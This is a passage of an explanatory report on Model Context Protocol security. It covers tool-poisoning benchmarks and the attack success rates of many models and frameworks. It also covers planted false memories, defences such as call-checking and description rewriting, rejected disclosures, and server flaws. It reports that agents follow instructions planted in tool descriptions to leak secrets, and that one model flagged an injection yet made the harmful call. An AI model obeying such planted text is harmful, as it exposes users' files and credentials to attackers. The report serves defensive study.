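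The study tested commands, not changed tool definitions, which are longer and may be harder to judge. If the firm has 200 employees and each receives the same prompt about a poisoned description, about 173 would approve it at the study's average rate. Ignoring small edits would reduce the number of prompts, but it would be risky because a poisoned description may differ from a harmless one by a single sentence.

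The firm would do better to have one administrator approve changes for everybody, with the old and new text side by side. At the rate found by MCPEvol-Bench, at least 32 definitions in a collection of 100 tools would change between the first and latest versions. An administrator can read that many carefully if the job includes time for it, and the other employees would see only the prompts about their own work.

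## How often poisoned descriptions work, and what stops them

If the firm's administrator reads a changed tool definition but misses a poisoned sentence, the assistant may or may not obey it, depending on the model, the software around the model and any checks on the assistant's calls. Researchers have tested all three, usually by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of test runs in which the agent followed the planted instruction.

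### MCPTox, the first large test

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large benchmark of tool poisoning, contains 1,348 malicious test cases built around 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones and gave the model an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned description. The benchmark recorded the calls that models produced, so it measures whether a model would attempt the harmful act, not whether harm followed.

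MCPTox tested 20 configurations of 16 models. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text and carried on with the user's request.

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning.

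| Qwen3 size, in billions of parameters | Attack success without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. The evidence on size is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter model was the least vulnerable of the four and the largest model did better than the 32-billion one.

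### Testing attacks that really run

Shaikh and Montaruli found that all 12 configurations they examined passed descriptions to the model without validation. They also tested what happens when the resulting calls run, combining the same 12 configurations with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. They ran the tests in July 2026 and published the study that November.

In each run, the agent had access to a genuine server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned definitions. A shared folder contained a made-up secret. The agent received a harmless request, and the researchers' software then looked for two kinds of evidence:

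- a tool call that the agent actually sent and that matched the attack, for example because it contained the secret
- a request arriving at a test server that stood in for the attacker's

Either was enough to count the attack as successful. A call that the model wrote but the framework never sent did not count.

The full grid has 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs, but 237 ended in errors and the researchers skipped 268, many of them because four frameworks didn't support the interface that GPT-5.5 needs. That leaves 9,215 valid runs. With V for successful attacks and R for runs in which the agent resisted, the overall rate is

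V / (V + R) = 2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) ≈ 22.9%.

Dividing by all 9,720 runs would give 21.7%, but that would count runs that crashed or never took place as resisted attacks. The errors don't change the result much. The rate would be 22.4% if they all counted as resistance and 24.9% if they all counted as successful attacks.

The 2,113 successes fall into three grades of evidence:

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
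|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a call that matched the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The test server received a request, but not the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The test server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The study therefore confirmed the theft of a secret in only 2.8% of valid runs. That figure understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the test server. In a real attack, the malicious server's owner would already have whatever the call contained. The evidence of harm is weaker in another 290 runs, where the agent read a planted file but sent nothing out.

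The results were stable. A second complete run changed the overall rate by 0.1 points, and 93.5% of individual runs had the same outcome both times. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a separate study of older GPT models, found that tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs. The two studies' rates are probably close by coincidence, since the models and attacks were different.

### Differences between models

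The choice of model mattered far more than anything else Shaikh and Montaruli varied. These are nine of their 18 models:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
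| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Refusals have become common in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description as the reason. The most susceptible models complied and showed no sign of detecting the attack.

However, in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the planted text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. If the host runs the call at the same moment it shows the model's warning to the employee, the employee sees the warning too late to stop it.

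A low rate can also have causes other than resistance. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox but only 3.6% here. The researchers didn't measure how often each model completed its task without poisoning, so a model that struggles to use tools would look safe. Claude Opus 4.8's low rate is more convincing evidence of resistance because the model also refused explicitly in many cases.

### Differences between frameworks

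Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was OpenAI's API without any framework, at 25.3%, so the frameworks in this group added no protection on average. The differences among the nine were no larger than chance would be expected to produce (chi-squared test, p = 0.91), though the test is only a rough guide because the runs shared the same models and scenarios.

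Two frameworks had lower rates, for reasons unrelated to the content of descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a tool if another tool already has the same name. Fourteen scenarios reused a genuine tool's name, so 250 runs ended before the model received anything. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate would be 123 / 492 = 25.0%, the same as the others. The rule would also interrupt legitimate work, because many ordinary servers share tool names. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its software for running calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still wrote the harmful call, so a different setup could have sent it.

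The smolagents framework did worse than the rest, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions, and Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses safety training that used the usual format.

Rates for individual models varied more than the averages did. Across the nine similar configurations, a model's rate typically varied by about 10 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. A firm that has chosen a model should therefore still test it in the framework it plans to use.

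### Whether abler models are more vulnerable

The newer results don't support MCPTox's finding as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as the older Mistral Large 2, and more vulnerable than a much smaller Mistral model. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a company's investment in safety training predicts its models' resistance better than their size or age does. They acknowledge that some models may instead have resisted because they had seen similar attacks in training, since all 45 scenarios build on published techniques.

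MCPTox's cases still work against some recent models. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 32.5% for Qwen-3.8-27B, 56.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates are high, but each covers only the group of cases that worked best against that model, so they aren't comparable with MCPTox's 36.5% average. OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool responses gave Luna a rate of 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two tests use different attacks, and a model that does well on one evidently won't always do well on the other.

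Skill at following instructions probably makes a model easier to exploit unless it has also been trained to distrust instructions in tool text. Some companies now seem to train their models this way, but a buyer can't infer from a model's general ability that it has had this training.

### One attempt compared with many

The 45 scenarios were fixed and the same for every model. Nobody studied a refusal, rewrote the text and tried again, as a real attacker could. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

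1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, an attacker who made fifteen independent attempts would have about a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model may resist every version of the same idea. But the calculation shows why a firm shouldn't read 0.4% as the chance that a determined attacker gets through.

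The security company Gray Swan runs a broader prompt injection test that gives attackers several attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5, and 2.0% against the newer Claude Opus 5. Some attacks therefore still succeed against the most resistant models, though much less often than against the weaker models in the cross-framework study.

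That study has other limits. It covered 12 of about 50 configurations that support MCP, used single exchanges instead of long conversations, and checked only for data leaving the agent's control. All the servers ran on the researchers' own machine. This last limit probably matters least, because a remote server sends the same definitions over the web, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Scanning descriptions for suspicious text

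A host or registry could scan each description before the model receives it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%). It also flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from ordinary public servers, a false alarm rate of 7.2%. Six of those nine were honest descriptions that told the model to use a neighbouring tool.

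For a firm with 100 honest tools, that would mean about seven false alarms at installation, which one administrator could easily handle. The bigger problem is that the scanner misses more than half of the scenarios. Stricter wording rules would catch only some of those, because the scanner reads only tool descriptions and can't inspect text that arrives later in a tool's results.

Cisco's widely available mcp-scanner did worse in independent testing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied the scanner's offline rules to recorded agent sessions. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of those without a detectable attack, so its alarms didn't help identify the dangerous sessions. In some sessions the tampering was only in the server's code, which the scanner didn't examine. The test left out the language-model analysis that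 Cisco also offers.

### Five rejected disclosures

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing. All five were rejected, for these reasons:

| Software and subject of the report | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| MCP's software development kit: tools that change after approval | The host should review tool calls; a change notice can't protect users, because the attacker controls it |
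| LangChain: authenticity of tool information | The library should pass information on exactly as the server provides it |
| LangChain: skipped checks on the inputs to MCP tools | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft's AutoGen: changes to a tool's schema | An attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| Deepset's Haystack: tool poisoning | This is trusted configuration, and users should vet outside servers |

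AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, so Microsoft's answer isn't about any of the frameworks in the main test. Deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

A client can detect a changed definition without a change notice by comparing fingerprints, but the framework code that the researchers inspected doesn't do this. Reviewing calls at the host depends on people noticing problems, and few testers in Anthropic's study did.

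### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, or add warnings to its context. *ToolFence* (2026) compares both approaches with filters and checks at run time, on 150 MCPTox cases. These are some of its results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3% | 60.4% |
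| Repeat Prompt | Reminds the model of the user's request | 38.4% | 59.1% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction | 30.3% | 49.4% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious outside text | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| CaMeL | Controls the flow of data at run time | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| ToolFence | Checks each call at run time | 7.2% | 59.4% |

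The two trained versions lost nine to eleven points of ordinary task success and still followed about a third of the attacks. This is consistent with the low rates of the newest Claude models, whose makers can build in resistance throughout training. But it suggests that a firm can't easily add the same resistance to an older open model.

Warnings can have a large effect but are easy to undermine. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) installed a malicious tool with a label telling the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code was unavailable. The label reduced the share of runs in which the model went along with the attack from 90.6% to 9.4%. Adding a false record to the agent's memory that the user had approved the tool raised the share to 61.7%, and a note that such records were unverified brought it down to 4.4%.

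The wording of the label mattered, since filler text of the same length had almost no effect. The effect also depended on the model. Of the three Han tested, one tended to follow the label over the false memory, and the other two tended to follow the memory. Han therefore treats labels as a soft gate that can't replace permissions or human review. The instruction is also impractical for remote servers. The assistant can't read the weather server's code, so a model that obeyed the label would never ask for a forecast.

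### Replacing the author's description

The host can also discard the server author's description and generate its own from the tool's code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts the relevant code, has a language model describe it, then runs the tool to check the description. An instruction planted in the original description never reaches the agent's model.

Generating a description took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013. Across 208 tasks, agents with the new descriptions succeeded 4.3% more often than those with the originals. The rewritten descriptions that Hasan and colleagues tested also had benefits apart from security.

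This moves the problem into the code, which the same author writes. By altering names in the code, Ye and colleagues misled the generator between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. An attack that works about half the time is a serious threat, though they call their system resilient because the rate didn't climb steadily over 15 rounds of attempts. The method also needs source code in Python or TypeScript, which the firm won't have for most remote servers. And it assumes that the code isn't malicious, so a tool like postmark-mcp could receive an accurate description and still steal mail if nobody acted on what the description revealed.

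### Checking each call before it runs

Runtime defences check each call the model proposes after it has read the poisoned text. In *ToolFence*, a language model first turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. It uses a reviewed list of tools and never receives the server authors' descriptions. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the permitted ones. For example, a request to pay $100 to BillPay permits one payment of that amount to that recipient. A separate model reviews any call that the permitted list doesn't cover.

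This would have stopped the email attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. If the employee asks the assistant to write to a named customer, the address has to come from the request or from an approved lookup, such as the firm's address book. An address planted in a weather tool's description comes from neither.

The check on values provides most of the protection. When the researchers removed it in a test on another benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Tasks took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, compared with 6.3 seconds without any defence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

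ToolFence did much worse against attacks spread over many steps, 38.3% of which succeeded with Llama 3.3 70B. It also can't stop an attack when the user's own request contains the attacker's details. In one test, the request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's, and ToolFence allowed the payment.

Li and colleagues built PACE on a similar principle. It derives permissions from the user's request, then checks where a tool call's inputs came from and what the call would do. On the MCPTox cases, it cut attack success rates from 32.5% to 0%, from 56.5% to 2.6%, and from 86.9% to 2.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna refused 28.6% of requests with PACE and 28.0% without it. A simple list of allowed tools reduced Luna's attack success rate to 16.3%, but Luna then refused 55.8% of requests.

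PACE is one of the few defences here tested against an attacker who adapted. On 30 targets from a different benchmark, the search for working attacks succeeded 21 times against an undefended agent and never against PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. How much PACE reduces normal performance also varies by task. The loss was at most three points on the full benchmarks, but on a smaller sample from one of them, task success fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

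A third system, *AgentBouncer* (2026), checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another machine. In tests on programming agents, it reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task. The attacks weren't specific to tool descriptions, and the method can't check code running on a remote server, but it could limit what a malicious local server does with an employee's files.

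### Counting false alarms

The developers of each defence usually test it on cases they chose themselves, and they count false alarms in different ways. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own filter, CASCADE, and show how much the counting method matters. The filter can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Its false alarm rate is 11.70% if both blocks and referrals of harmless requests count, and 1.51% if only blocks do.

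The lower figure understates the work of using CASCADE, which sent 68.5% of all requests to a person. About 70% of the test requests were malicious, so the share would be lower in normal use. But CASCADE also referred about one in ten harmless requests. At that rate, a firm whose assistant makes 2,000 harmless requests a day would have around 200 to review, the kind of load that leads people to approve requests without reading them.

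Adding a local language model to review doubtful cases cut the referrals to 38.6% of requests. Each review took about 2.5 seconds, and the share of harmless requests that CASCADE blocked outright rose from 1.51% to 4.73%.

Other published rates vary just as widely. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite one defence, MCPShield, that rejected between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on the model behind it. Another combination of defences had a false alarm rate of 21.6% and reduced task success from 93.5% to 78.4%. The firm can't determine from these figures which defence would suit it best. It would have to run the candidates on a sample of its own employees' requests and count every blocked call and referral.

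## Whether enforcement can be made consistent across different systems

The firm can test several defences on its own employees' requests and install the one that works best, but this protects only one assistant. The assistant's work also passes through a file server, a mail server and the invoice checker, and a different company may have built each of them. Consistent enforcement would give the same rule the same effect in all of these systems. That involves three separate goals:

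| Goal | Example of success | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every implementation makes the required checks | Every MCP server rejects tokens issued for another server | One server skips the audience check |
| A rule means the same in each protocol | An employee's approval covers one action in both MCP and A2A | The approval covers one tool call in MCP, but an undefined amount of work in A2A |
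| A restriction survives the passage from one system to the next | The invoice checker can search only the records that the employee may see | The checker's own token opens every customer's records |

Meeting one goal doesn't guarantee the others. If every server checked audiences perfectly, the assistant could still mail a customer's folder to a stranger.

### Following one rule through the example

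Suppose the firm's rule is that customers' files never leave the firm. The firm first has to decide what the rule covers. It includes summaries, because a summary can disclose as much as the file itself. Employees often send customers their own contracts, so the firm makes an exception for those.

| Stage | What can enforce the rule | Where the rule drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The file server returns a contract | Scopes and the server's policy limit who can read it | MCP has no standard label for where the text may go next |
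| The host gives the text to the model | The host can record where the text came from | MCP doesn't require this, so another host might not do it |
| The mail server receives a message | The server can check the recipient | The server can't tell which file the text came from |
| The assistant writes to the invoice checker over A2A | The host can remove customer data first | A2A has no standard label for the restriction |
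| The checker uses its own tools | A contract between the two companies | The firm can't see these calls |

The two companies could agree on their own label, since Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A extensions can add new data and requirements. But the checker would read the label only after the file had left the firm, so the host has to enforce this rule before it sends anything.

A draft MCP extension for file transfers shows how easily the rule can fail even when a host asks for approval. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to save a contract in an online folder. Under the draft, which Model Context Protocol published in November 2026, the transfer works like this:

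1. The host asks the employee to approve sending the file. If nobody is present, the firm's policy decides.
2. The client sends the server the file's name, type and size, but not its contents.
3. The server checks permissions and storage space, then returns an address for the upload.
4. The client sends the file directly to that address and repeats the original call.
5. The server confirms that the file arrived and runs the tool.

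The model never receives the file's contents or the upload address, so it can't repeat either elsewhere. But the employee approves the transfer before the host has the destination address, and a malicious server could supply one that the server's owner controls. The draft recommends that hosts accept only addresses on an approved list, but whether this will be compulsory is undecided. If it stays a recommendation, two hosts could follow the extension correctly and treat the same upload differently.

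### Optional rules and old versions

Many of the protections described in earlier sections are optional, including login in MCP and signatures on Agent Cards. About 40% of the MCP servers visible on the internet require no login. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP formally allows new capabilities to be optional, versioned extensions instead of part of the core protocol. This keeps MCP small enough to implement, but a rule in an extension works only between systems that support it.

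Old versions will also remain in use. MCP now plans a release every six months but must keep a deprecated feature for at least twelve, so a feature deprecated in one release will normally still be valid in the next. Even after a feature is removed, nobody can make the owner of an old server update it. A host can refuse to connect to such servers, but the firm may depend on one of them.

### Different assumptions about trust

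Protocols also differ in what they expect the other party to prove. Anbiaee and colleagues compared the architectures, trust assumptions and interaction patterns of MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora. They identified twelve protocol-level risks and rated the likelihood and impact of each during a system's creation, operation and updating. These ratings are qualitative, so they are better for finding weak points than for ranking the protocols precisely.

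The comparison shows why a rule is hard to translate between protocols: a firm enforcing the same policy would have to rely on different evidence in each. Suppose the firm allows its assistant to work only with approved companies. In A2A it could check the key that signed an Agent Card, and in ANP it could check a decentralised identifier. Agora assumes that agents cooperate and has no explicit threat model, so the firm would have to add its own check.

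Anbiaee and colleagues also stated one risk as a falsifiable claim and tested it. MCP doesn't require a host to verify which provider's tool it is about to run. They connected several servers and measured how often a call reached the wrong provider under different rules for resolving tool names. The rule depends on the host, so two assistants with the same servers could send the same request to different companies, especially since repeated tool names are common.

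### Rules the protocols can't express

Suppose the firm wants two managers to approve any transfer of customer files, with a record of who objected. Kang and Diponegoro (2026) study rules of this kind. They use "governance" to mean how a group of agents makes decisions together, so a protocol that has access control can still score low in their study.

The paper draws six requirements from organisational theory, research on groups of agents, and standards for companies: membership, deliberation, voting, keeping a record of dissent, escalation to a person, and an audit trail. Based on a reading of five specifications, it gives each one 2 points per requirement for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none, so the maximum score is 12.

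| Protocol | Requirements with partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. None of the five protocols fully supported any requirement, and none supported voting, dissent or human escalation at all.

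The scoring gives a protocol credit only for what its specification defines, so being able to carry a vote as ordinary message content doesn't count. MCP already let a server ask the user for input during a tool call, but Kang and Diponegoro counted this as a request for information because the protocol had no rule for when a decision had to go to someone with authority. They used the November 2025 revision, and the July revision changed how such requests are sent without adding one.

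The firm can still build the two-manager rule into its own host. But an outside agent would have difficulty recognising the managers' decision, because the two companies have no shared format for it. Kang and Diponegoro think A2A could add such a format through an extension, although they found that nobody had proposed one. They consider MCP a poorer fit, since each agent would have to act as both client and server. They expected the gap to narrow within six to twelve months of their June study, but MCP's November roadmap includes no plans for voting or recorded dissent.

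It isn't clear that a protocol should define these things, since most tool calls don't need a vote and companies make decisions in very different ways. But someone has to enforce a rule that stays outside the protocol, and the parties don't agree on who that is. When researchers reported poisoned tool descriptions, the makers of agent frameworks said that the host, the server's owner or the user was responsible. Each answer made sense for that company's own software, but together they meant that no one had promised the firm to check the descriptions.

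### The same flaw in five organisations

Shared standards do not seem to stop even well-resourced teams from making the same basic mistake in their MCP servers. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) describes how independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the same flaw to five organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five fixed it.

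The flaw is server-side request forgery, in which a server accepts an address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. Anyone who can influence the agent can then make the server contact internal systems that outsiders can't reach. This makes the server a confused deputy, because it uses its own network access on behalf of someone who lacks that access.

The missing checks differed in detail:

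- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases didn't restrict redirects or check the final network address. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity score of 8.0 and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and a guard against names that change their destination after a check.
- JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked addresses against an approved list, while the other fetched whatever address it received. Mohiuddin rated the flaw as medium severity, and the bank deployed a fix.
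- Weaviate limited the addresses in its Google module to Google's own services.

Google's toolbox already did some basic cleaning of the values it received, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. The flaw arose later, when the server followed a redirect. JPMorgan's team had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the copied code didn't cause the flaw in that server.

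In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes support this prediction only weakly, because Mohiuddin chose where to look and the report doesn't give the number of servers that had no flaw, so nobody can calculate a rate. Request forgery was also common in web software long before MCP. MCP adds many new servers that accept values from models, which may read text from strangers. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers still have open findings.

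*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF by the same researcher, asserts that MCP defines no normative security requirements. This goes too far, since MCP does, for instance, require servers to reject tokens that were not issued for them. The criticism is more reasonable for what a server does after it accepts a call, where the protocol leaves most decisions to the developer.

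A written warning doesn't ensure consistent enforcement either. MCP advises servers to check the "Origin" header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*, Google's toolbox gave users no way to validate the origin's host before version 0.25.0. The fix added an option to list permitted hosts, but to keep existing installations working, the default still accepts all hosts and prints a warning at startup. An operator who updates without setting the option is therefore still unprotected. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11624 (GCVE-0-2026-11624)* lists no known exploitation.

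Akamai found other familiar errors in three more MCP servers for databases, including missing authentication and unchecked input in database queries. MCP gives all these servers a common message format, but it doesn't provide input checks. A shared library that refused internal addresses by default would probably prevent more of these mistakes than more written advice would.

### Conformance tests and graded libraries

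The MCP specification is written in English, and the developers of each software library translate it into code. Two libraries can therefore behave differently even when the developers of both claim to comply. MCP's maintainers can find some of these differences with conformance tests, which send a library a known sequence of messages and check its responses against the specification.

Tests for changes to the Model Context Protocol used to be written late, if at all. Under a newer rule, a change to observable behaviour can't become final until it has a test. A separate file must list every "must" and "should" in the proposal, with the check that covers each one or a reason it has none. The rule doesn't apply to changes that were already final.

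The results help to place each official library in one of three tiers, which Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the specification's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs, including serious security flaws | Fixed within 7 days | Fixed within two weeks | No requirement |

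With a release every six months, a Tier 2 library could finish supporting one revision just as the next one appears.

Official libraries can receive very different grades. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* describes an August 2026 audit of the official library for the PHP programming language. The library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and 38 of its 40 failures concerned authorization. The missing features included the issuer check and the step-up flow for extra permissions. The library's developers had listed these gaps openly, and the audit placed it in Tier 3. The Ruby library has reached Tier 1 with a 100% pass rate, according to Model Context Protocol.

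However, a 100% score leaves out tests that are pending, skipped or in dispute, and tests for experimental features. If a library fails to do something it "should" do, the test gives a warning instead of a failure. No tier requires support for extensions, so even if the file-transfer draft made its list of approved addresses compulsory, a Tier 1 library could ignore the whole extension.

The tests also examine only behaviour that the other party can observe. They can't check how a host displays a tool's description to an employee, and they don't cover general advice on making software harder to attack. JPMorgan's server could have passed a test of its messages with a client and still contacted the wrong address. The grade also applies only to the library, and a developer can use a highly graded library carelessly when building a server. Anyone may run the tests on a finished product, though,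 so the firm could ask its suppliers for their results.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an MCP extension that lets a company decide centrally which servers its employees can use. In ordinary MCP, each employee approves each server separately, and a security team may have no overview of those approvals. The extension became stable in June 2026. Model Context Protocol describes this sequence:

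1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider, the service that manages its staff accounts.
2. The identity provider checks the firm's policy, which can depend on the employee's group and role.
3. If the policy allows access, the client receives a signed assertion about the employee.
4. The client exchanges the assertion for an access token from the MCP server's own authorization server.

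The exchange is a direct request between programs, so the employee doesn't see a consent page for each server. Anthropic, which supports the extension in Claude, tells server developers that their authorization server must validate the assertion before issuing a token. The outside service also keeps some control; Atlassian, for example, still issues its own tokens with its own scopes.

Central control by an administrator makes enforcement more consistent within one company. The administrator can withdraw a server from everybody at once, and one audit trail records the decisions. The company can also stop employees from mistakenly connecting their personal accounts to work tools, which removes one way for customers' files to leave. Since people approve most of the prompts they see, replacing many of those prompts with one considered decision is probably an improvement, but a mistake by the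 administrator then affects every employee in the group.

The identity provider sees that the assistant obtained a token for the mail server, but not the later messages or their recipients. Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up*, from a company that sells software for managing MCP, describes the extension as determining only whether a given user may access a given server.

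The extension also works only if the identity provider, the client and the service all support it. At launch, Okta was the only identity provider that did. Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code supported it as clients, and so did seven services, including Asana, Figma and Linear. The extension is for MCP, so the A2A link to the invoice checker needs a separate arrangement.

### Gateways that check every call

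After login, all calls pass through a gateway, where a firm can apply one policy to servers from many suppliers. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes a gateway where administrators choose which servers developers may register and which tool calls need approval. Administrators write the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and can also restrict servers that run on the user's own machine.

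Since the July revision, a gateway can block a "delete" tool by reading only the request's headers. But the message body also contains the tool's name, which may differ from the one in the headers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that such mismatches can let requests bypass security controls. The gateway therefore relies on the server to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

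To protect customers' files, the gateway has to read each message's recipient and contents as well as the tool's name. Even then, it may not recognise a file that the model has summarised. It could keep a record of what the assistant read earlier, but it would then be close to doing the host's job of tracking data.

Some traffic may bypass the gateway, since a local server can communicate with the host through standard input and output. In the file-transfer draft, a file may go directly to outside storage while the gateway receives only its name and size. The draft also allows uploading to an address under the gateway, which would suit the firm better. With either upload route, the gateway cannot monitor what the invoice checker does with an invoice.

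### Controls that don't depend on the model

A firm can also limit what the assistant's software can do, regardless of the model's output. The Agent Client Protocol, which is unrelated to IBM's ACP, connects code editors with programming agents. Under this protocol, the client reads and writes files itself and is responsible for checking each operation, even if the agent has already requested permission. Clients "should" either refuse access to paths outside the permitted folders or ask the user, and should also ask before changing files that control approvals.

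Operating systems can apply a similar limit. Microsoft requires explicit user permission before an agent can use its MCP connector to reach files on a Windows computer, and an administrator can deny access. The employee's firm could go further and let the assistant's computer connect only to approved network addresses. The file then wouldn't reach an upload address supplied by a malicious server, even if the model, the host and the employee had all approved the transfer.

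These controls are the most dependable part of the firm's defence because they give the same result with every model, but they are blunt. A network filter has to allow traffic to the mail provider, and it can't distinguish a brochure from a customer's contract inside an encrypted connection. A folder permission can keep a file from the assistant, but it has no further effect once the assistant is allowed to read the file. These controls therefore work best for files the assistant doesn't need.

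### Whether the July revision shifted security to developers

Several security specialists argue that the 2026-07-28 revision made consistency harder. Kale writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Meiri, a security research manager at Akamai, wrote before the release that building critical security boundaries would be "entirely up to the developers".

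The maintainers changed the protocol because developers wanted servers that were more reliable and could handle more traffic. Model Context Protocol calls the removal of sessions one of developers' most frequent requests. A server can now keep track of information between calls by issuing a handle, an identifier that the model includes in its next call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools.

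Kale objects to handles being visible in the conversation, because planted text might lead the model to reveal a handle or to use one that somebody else supplied. If the server treats the handle alone as proof of permission, anyone who has it can act on another user's work. The server should instead check on every request that the handle belongs to the person named by the access token. A2A's conversation contexts need the same ownership check.

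Kale is right that this duty now falls more visibly on developers, but the old design also required servers to check who was using a session identifier, because it could be copied. The phrase "stolen credential" applies only if a server accepts handles without checking who is using them. Many small servers may well do this, because their developers have no security team to warn them against it.

The revision moved other duties into the protocol, adding the issuer check and the limit on reusing credentials, which both used to depend more on the developer's knowledge. SC Media reports that the revision makes OAuth 2.1 mandatory, but authorization as a whole remains optional. It is fair to say that the protocol became stricter about login and left each server to protect stored state.

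The new request pattern can also help developers get confirmation from the user. A server can pause a call and return a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to ask for confirmation this way before running a query that would delete data. This was difficult under the old design because Supabase's servers don't keep sessions.

### Work at the standards bodies

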